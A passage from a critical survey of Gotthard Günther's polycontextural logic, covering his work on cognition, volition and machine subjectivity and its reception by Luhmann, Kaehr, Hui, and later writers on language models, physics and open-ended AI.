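The definition causes a problem for the thesis, because if nothing can be more general than the alternative that defines a contexture, it is unclear how there can be several contextures. Günther could reply that each contexture's alternative is the most general for someone inside it. But the claim that there are many contextures is about all of them together, and it is presumably either true or false. He would have to explain which contexture, if any, the person making it is in.

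### Knowing and willing

In *Cognition and Volition*, published in a short version in 1971 and in full in 1979, Günther applies these ideas to an old dispute about whether reason governs the will or the will governs reason. Thomas Aquinas favoured reason and Duns Scotus the will, and Günther sees the same dispute between Hegel and Kant. He thinks both sides wrongly assumed that reason and will are separate faculties. He argues that nobody thinks without a will to think or wants anything without some idea of what they want. He therefore treats knowing and willing as one activity that runs in two directions.

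In cognition, the environment acts on the subject. The subject has to accept the facts as they are, but an alternative between affirming and denying remains within the mind. In volition, the subject acts on the environment. The alternative now lies outside the mind, and the subject has to settle it. Simon (2016) summarises this as a feedback loop that runs from the environment through cognition to the subject and back through volition.

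Günther illustrates volition with the medieval example of Buridan's ass, which stands midway between two equally attractive bundles of hay. If its surroundings determined everything it did, it would starve, but it eats. Günther says that an act of will is as fully caused as an avalanche, whereas many people have concluded that the will must be free of causes. The causes pass through the animal, which has a picture of the world, and gain structure in the process. He calls this "image-induced" causality, and takes freedom to be an addition to the physical causes rather than a gap in them. This is a clear improvement on his 1957 search for gaps in causation.

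His account of when this happens is less convincing. He says that the environment is in control when its structure is more complex than the subject's, and that the subject has to act when its own structure is more complex. But the ass needs hardly any structure to avoid starving, since a rule such as "if the bundles are equal, take the left one" would be enough.

Günther introduces the proemial relation, from the Greek for "prelude", to connect the two directions. He distinguishes a relator, which does the relating, from its relata, the things it relates. An ordinary exchange turns R(x, y) into R(y, x) and leaves the relator R unchanged. In the proemial relation, the relator at one level becomes a relatum at the next level up. An atom, for example, relates its particles to one another, but within a molecule it is one of the parts being related. Günther finds this relation implicit in Hegel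 and credits the theologian Karl Heim, whose work he had read as a schoolboy, with describing it correctly in 1904.

Günther claims that switching between knowing and willing has this form. When a subject turns from knowing to willing, the order of subject and object also reverses, because the side that was dominant now gives way. Changing from snow skis to water skis, by contrast, only swaps one thing for another. He concludes that neither reason nor will is permanently dominant, and that their relation is a heterarchy in McCulloch's sense.

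He tries to show this with three-valued tables for Δ and ∇, the two circular functions of 1957, which he now builds from functions that rank the values from top to bottom. An ordinary machine could therefore easily implement heterarchy, as McCulloch's six neurons had already suggested. Günther says that it does not matter which value stands for knowing and which for willing, so the tables illustrate a circle but do not show that knowing and willing form one.

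The proemial relation also has more ordinary analogues. In Lisp, a programming language from the late 1950s, a function can run in one line and be the input to another function in the next. Günther would probably have said that this only rearranges finished relations and misses the act of relating. He left others, above all Rudolf Kaehr, to turn this difference into a working formalism.

### What a machine can and cannot have

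*Cognition and Volition* leaves open the possibility of a machine with subjectivity. Günther notes that computers already imitate some processes that people fifty years earlier had thought beyond nature. He also holds that reality, including its subjects, is fully determined and therefore a legitimate object of "cybernetic design". But he denies subjectivity to the machines of his day. In his view, they are not aware of the difference between their own processes and what those processes are about, so they cannot refer to the world, let alone to themselves. Even ILLIAC IV, a supercomputer designed at Illinois, imitates only "the mechanisms of a subjectless Universe".

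Günther says nothing more is possible "for the time being", because nobody has a theory of subjectivity that one could turn into an algorithm. His best evidence that the theory is missing is that nobody has built the machine. He assumes the theory has to come first, but people built working steam engines well before they had a science of thermodynamics.

In 1962 Günther had been stricter. He wrote that even if engineers built something that behaved exactly like a conscious being, it would be "arrant nonsense" to say that the computer was conscious. As phenomena, the machine's consciousness and ours would be the same, but in their nature they would differ as much as any two things can. His reason was that evolution produced us without a designer over billions of years, while self-aware people would have made the machine quickly and from other materials. But things with different histories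 can be alike, as vitamins from a factory and from an orange are. He also said that a successful machine would leave us as ignorant as ever of what a personal ego is. If so, we could hardly be certain that the machine lacked one.

### Time, the new and nothingness

Günther also wrote about related subjects in these years, and some of the papers are in the collection of Illinois reports that Kaehr edited. In his 1967 paper on time and self-reference, he argues that classical logic describes a timeless world, whereas a system that refers to itself needs a logic that includes time. "The Historical Category of the New", from 1970, adopts Hegel's idea that nature repeats itself and only history produces anything truly new. In Günther's terms, novelty requires a new contexture, not just a rearrangement of what an existing one contains.

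After leaving Illinois, Günther taught in Hamburg, where he died in 1984. His last large idea was a "negative language" made of chains of negations. Ordinary language describes what exists, and he wanted this one to give instructions for making what does not yet exist. With three values, for example, one negation swaps 1 with 2 and another swaps 2 with 3. Alternating them produces all six possible orders of the values and returns to the start after six steps. Günther intended such closed circuits to be the words of the language.

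Günther came to think of what Heidegger had called nothingness as the region in which the will has something to do. His chains of negations are exact, but a sequence of swaps does not by itself determine what to build. The third volume of his collected papers, *Beiträge zur Grundlegung einer operationsfähigen Dialektik*, accordingly lists will, creation and work together on its title page. McCulloch had pointed him to this idea years before, when he gave Günther his battered copy of Heidegger's *Being and Time*. Günther did not much care for Heidegger and accepted the book reluctantly, but McCulloch insisted that nothingness was exactly where the central problem of cybernetics lay, which was how to map the process of life onto lifeless matter.

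## Critics, followers and present-day readers, 1962–2026

The earliest published criticism concerned Günther's logic rather than his ideas about machines. In 1959 he published the first volume of *Idee und Grundriß einer nicht-Aristotelischen Logik* ("Idea and Outline of a Non-Aristotelian Logic"), which Kaehr calls his main work. The logician Kurt Gödel took an interest in the project, though this does not mean he thought it had succeeded. According to Kronthaler, Gödel had recommended Günther for his 1952 research grant, and the two corresponded while Günther worked out his ideas.

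### The first reviewers

Several reviews of the book used its title as their own. Oskar Becker (1963) explained that Günther wrote it because he thought mathematicians had developed formal logic beyond all expectation without any real effect on philosophy. Helmar Frank (1968) explained its thesis. Logicians assume that a true sentence holds for every object it covers and for everyone who thinks it. Günther believed that they had never examined the second assumption, and he regarded this oversight as the mark of all "Aristotelian" logic, including modern symbolic logic.

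Hermann Schmitz (1961), a philosopher at Kiel, wrote by far the longest of these reviews. He noted how much Günther expected of the new logic, including a new type of human being and a new dimension of history. In his 1963 preface, Günther cites the review, which he dates to 1962, as an example of resistance to his view that the difference between I and Thou matters to a logical calculus. There is an obvious case for that resistance, because if all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal whether you or I draw the conclusion.

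Günther replied that such critics were not versed in cybernetic logic. He pointed to MacKay, who had just described a technical counterpart of the I–Thou distinction, and inferred that the distinction matters to formal logic. This doesn't follow, because engineers can also build a technical counterpart of the difference between hot and cold, and logic has no special rules for temperature.

The American philosopher David Kaplan provided a better defence in the 1970s, when he built a formal logic for words like "I" and "now", in which the truth of a sentence depends on who is speaking and when. "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. Günther was therefore right that the speaker's position can matter to a calculus. But Kaplan needed only the values true and false, together with a record of the speaker, time and place, whereas Günther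 had assumed that a logic that accounts for speakers must have more values.

### Lenk and the editors

The philosopher of technology Hans Lenk attacked *Das Bewußtsein der Maschinen* in 1971. The best-known reply comes from Joachim Paul and Eberhard von Goldammer, who edit Günther's works and openly support his ideas. They host his writings in the online archive Vordenker, and in 2002 they published a third edition of the book, adding a German version of *Cognition and Volition*. Kronthaler puts its print run at 1,075 copies, compared with 3,000 in 1957 and 2,000 in 1963, and attributes the new edition to the editors' enthusiasm rather than to demand.

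In the archive's 2016 note to Günther's text, the editors call Lenk's piece a *Verriss*, a savage review, but neither report nor answer his arguments. They suggest that he might have understood the book, and even liked it, if it had only described ordinary data processing. They also complain that German professors are backward.

They concede that when Günther wrote the book, he did not yet have contextures or kenograms, and that with them he could have made his case in more technical terms. Lenk was therefore attacking a version that Günther had already begun to replace. But these later concepts do not repair the weakest arguments of 1957, such as the inference from gaps in a three-valued table to reflection in objects.

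According to Kaehr, East German ideologists took Günther for an idealist, West German philosophers took him for a dialectical materialist, and the New Left ignored him, largely because the US Air Force paid him. The Moscow logician Alexander Zinovyev criticised the place-value system severely enough that Günther had to respond. Kaehr also quotes Günter Kröber, an East German philosopher who had promoted cybernetics. In 2000 Kröber judged attempts to model dialectical contradictions mathematically to be "at best of historical interest". He meant such attempts in general, and Kaehr plainly disagrees.

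### Is polycontextural logic a logic?

In the technical sense, a logic needs a semantics and a proof procedure as well as a notation. The semantics defines when a conclusion follows from its premises, usually by requiring that the conclusion be true whenever the premises are. The proof procedure lets anyone check this by following rules. Łukasiewicz's three-valued system had both by 1931, when Mordchaj Wajsberg gave it a set of axioms.

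Günther's tables determine the value of every compound statement, but not which value a valid inference must preserve. In his three-valued system, 2 means "false" at the place formed by 1 and 2, and "true" at the place formed by 2 and 3. A single negation would turn both 1 and 3 into 2, and since a second negation is supposed to undo the first, 1 and 3 would have to be the same. Günther avoids this by giving each place its own negation, which is consistent. But separate negations do not define a valid step from a premise at one place to a conclusion at another.

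Rudolf Kaehr (1942–2016) did the most to turn the tables into a working formalism. *Polykontexturale Logik* (Kaehr 1986), written with Thomas Mahler, sets out the programme and draws partly on a successful application to the Volkswagen Foundation. Kaehr and Mahler wanted to describe self-reference without contradiction, as when scientists observe a world that includes them. They distribute the conflicting descriptions over several contextures, each with its own classical logic, and join the contextures by a mediation they call "extra-logical". They reason that if each contexture and the mediation are free of contradiction, the whole can represent even paradoxes safely.

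That conclusion is premature, because two consistent railway timetables can still send two trains onto the same single track, even when the rule for combining them is consistent. Kaehr and Mahler would have to state the mediation as exactly as the logics it joins and then prove that the combination is consistent. In this text they neither define what follows from what across contextures nor give rules of proof. Twenty-four years after Günther introduced transjunction, they end by calling for a thorough formal examination of the theory.

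They also acknowledge how far ordinary computing can already handle self-reference. A recursive function calls itself and stops when it reaches the simplest case. A problem arises only when the calls never end, and moving them to different contextures would not make them end. There is no general method for determining in advance whether a function's calls will end.

Kaehr got further in other work. He adapted tableaux, a standard method that breaks a formula into parts to search for a counterexample, by labelling each line with the place it belongs to. He and Mahler also wrote programs that generate and combine kenogram patterns. In that limited sense, polycontextural logic does have a proof procedure. This is not very surprising, because a computer can check every row of any finite set of value tables.

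It is less clear that the system goes beyond classical logic. A classical logician can treat "p has the value 3" as a statement that is either true or false, and rebuild the tables from such statements. The Polish logician Roman Suszko argued in the 1970s that many-valued logics need only two properly logical values, because an inference either preserves what it is supposed to preserve or does not. Günther might not have minded, since his extra values marked places rather than further kinds of truth. But in that case his logic looks like an unusual way of organising two-valued logic, and anything more it offers has to come from its philosophical interpretation.

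Nobody built the machine that was supposed to use Günther's logic. In a 1970 funding proposal, which Kaehr quotes, Günther described a machine that would generate its own alternatives and choose among them. It would be able to reject the whole conceptual framework of its program while keeping some of the content and moving it to another contexture. But Congress had by then restricted the Defense Department to research with a clear military purpose, and the money for the Illinois laboratory ran out. According to Kaehr, Günther had wanted to have a trans-classical computer in his study before he died. Three-valued hardware alone would not have satisfied him. A team at Moscow State University had finished Setun, a computer with three-valued digits, in 1958, but its third value was just another digit for arithmetic. Kaehr and Mahler's programs run on ordinary computers.

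### Luhmann's society and Hui's Hegel

Günther's most influential reader was Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), a German sociologist who described modern society as a collection of systems made of communication. Each system sorts everything by its own pair of values, which Luhmann called a code. Courts use legal and illegal, science uses true and false, and the economy uses payment and non-payment. No system has authority over the others, so nobody can describe society from a position above them all. Luhmann called such a society polycontextural, a term he took from Günther.

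Luhmann also adopted Günther's idea of rejection. He used "rejection values" to describe how one system sets aside another's code without disputing either of its values. When a hospital considers an expensive operation, for example, the doctors ask whether the patient needs it, and the accountants ask whether anyone will pay. An accountant who finds the operation too expensive sets aside the doctors' question and asks a different one, without denying that the patient is ill. The distinction is useful because people often mistake a refusal to discuss a question for an answer to it.

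Luhmann left out Günther's calculus, including its place-value tables and morphograms. For formal support he relied more on the British mathematician George Spencer-Brown, whose *Laws of Form* begins from the act of drawing a distinction. Günther had wanted a logic for an I and a Thou, but Luhmann replaced the subject with systems of communication. His codes belong to those systems, and he placed people's minds in their environment.

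Luhmann's codes are not contextures by Günther's 1973 definition, because legal and illegal, like guilty and not guilty, mark off only a context. Luhmann kept the idea that there are several alternatives but dropped the requirement that each cover everything. This probably served him well, since he never had to explain how several alternatives could each do so.

Luhmann also showed little interest in machine consciousness. Vogd and Harth (2023), in *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen – die Mechanik des Bewusstseins*, observe that German readers, Luhmann included, took up polycontexturality rather than Günther's philosophy of technology. In a passage on computers that Vogd and Harth quote, Luhmann contrasts the visible surface of the screen with an invisible depth that can rebuild itself from moment to moment, but he does not ask whether the machine is conscious.

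Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology from Hong Kong, returned to a neglected side of Günther's work, his reading of Hegel. *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019) traces a line from Kant's and Hegel's accounts of organic form to cybernetics. By recursion Hui means a movement that returns to itself in order to determine itself, and that can absorb accidents on the way. He draws on Günther for recognising Hegel's reflection in the feedback of machines, but he is more worried by this than Günther was. If machines can take on the circular form that philosophers once reserved for living things, a single technological system might absorb everything, so Hui calls for a variety of technologies rooted in different cultures. His argument does not depend on Günther's place-value logic, and he seeks a plurality of cultures rather than of contextures.

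### Language models

Vogd and Harth, two sociologists at the University of Witten/Herdecke, ask how well Günther's account of machines holds now that language models exist. Their book grew out of a three-year project on a virtual assistant, and while writing it they used GPT-4, then a leading model, as a co-author or discussion partner.

Vogd and Harth start from the idea that producing information means marking something as relevant and screening out the rest. One of their examples is Aladdin, a system owned by the investment company BlackRock. Aladdin tells its users what deserves attention, and it managed more than 170 pension funds and 30,000 portfolios when they were writing. They hold that even a program with no freedom of choice interprets its data, because a slightly different program would have produced a different result. They also compare an AI to a child asked to tidy a room.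 Nobody can fully understand the behaviour of either, and they think this makes it natural to credit both with subjectivity.

This standard is far more generous than Günther's. The calculators he called "dead as a stone" in 1952 would meet it, since someone could have programmed them differently. Opacity is also weak evidence, because the weather is hard to predict too. Vogd and Harth expect machines with a subjective perspective in the near future, if they do not already exist. If Günther was right that we can only attribute an inner life to others and never observe it, a good conversation with GPT-4 cannot show whether such machines are already here.

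The book has a chapter on polycontextural logic, but this argument does not depend on it. Language models allow a more direct test. A model asked whether the number seven is green or blue will normally reply that numbers have no colour. That looks like a refusal of both values on offer, and it takes place on ordinary digital hardware. Günther could object that this is a rejection within a single contexture, like the court's when it declines jurisdiction. But he would then need to give an example of behaviour that counts as the deeper kind of rejection, and his tables do not contain one.

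### Trains and photons

Falk, Eichler and colleagues (2022), in *Physics is organized around transformations connecting contextures in a polycontextural world*, do use the tables. They imagine two trains passing each other at half the speed of light. An observer on the first train times a laser beam as it travels straight down from ceiling to floor. For an observer on the second train, the beam follows a longer, diagonal path. Because light has the same speed for both observers, the second measures a longer time than the first, and both measurements are correct.

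In the three-valued system, Falk and colleagues give each observer a different mixture of "and" and "or":

| Observer | Place 1/2 | Place 2/3 | Place 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first train | and | or | and |
| On the second train | or | and | and |
| Outside | and | and | and |

"And" here means accepting a claim only if both measurements confirm it. The two travellers apply it at different places, so each must conclude that the other is wrong. The outside observer applies it at both places and concludes that both travellers are right, each within a separate system of time.

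The tables do not produce this result. Falk and colleagues choose which table to give to whom, and the outsider can accept both measurements because they have chosen the table that allows it. The tables also say nothing about the size of the disagreement. That comes from Einstein's theory, which makes the second observer's time about 15 per cent longer. (The printed derivation contains two slips. It makes the second time shorter, and it works out the train's movement from the first observer's time instead of the second's. Neither affects the logic.)

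They concede that physicists could describe the trains in Aristotelian terms, and that Günther's logic only helps to picture the situation here. They also consider the obvious classical alternative of writing statements such as "X thinks that Y is wrong". They object that whoever fills in X and Y then becomes the real subject and treats the two people as objects. But whoever fills in Günther's tables does the same.

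Their most interesting suggestion is that physicists connect contextures with transformations, the formulas that convert one observer's measurements into another's. Kaehr's mediation lacked this kind of exact rule. But transformations also allow one theory to describe every observer's frame at once, which is a problem for Günther because polycontexturality denies that any contexture contains all the others.

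Falk and colleagues think Günther's logic becomes unavoidable in quantum physics, where different experiments can yield properties that do not fit together in a single classical scheme of events. Light, for example, behaves like a wave in one experiment and like a stream of particles in another. The problem is real, but in this part of the paper Günther's logic supplies only the vocabulary for describing it. Falk and colleagues no longer use the tables and instead rely on Heisenberg's uncertainty relation and the Fourier transform, a standard mathematical tool that converts a description by position into one by momentum.

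### Open-ended intelligence

In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026), Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues ask what would let an artificial intelligence keep forming new concepts and purposes indefinitely. They propose seven "laws". Under the fifth, polycontexturality, the system should keep several internally coherent logical domains side by side without forcing them into one verdict. A higher level mediates between them, as Günther's third contexture does between two others.

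Their reason comes from Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. A system that fails to settle such a statement, x, may still establish that x depends on two others, b and c. At least one of these must be undecidable too, because settling both would settle x. If b is undecidable, the system can split into two branches, one assuming b and the other assuming its negation. But the system cannot determine beforehand whether b is undecidable or merely difficult, and if it is merely difficult, one branch contains a hidden contradiction. Hegelich and colleagues therefore want the system to explore the branches separately, so that a contradiction in one does not affect the others.

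The reasoning is sound and classical throughout. Each branch is an ordinary theory in which proof works as usual. The main results rest on J. B. Rosser's stronger form of Gödel's theorem and on Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in a sequence by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The notation allows a system's judgements to have more than two values, but these proofs never use the extra values or transjunction. "Theory" could replace "contexture" in every proof without affecting the argument. Mathematicians have kept Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry apart in the same way since the nineteenth century. Günther's contribution is the advice not to merge the branches too early, which is a sensible design rule and needs no new logic.
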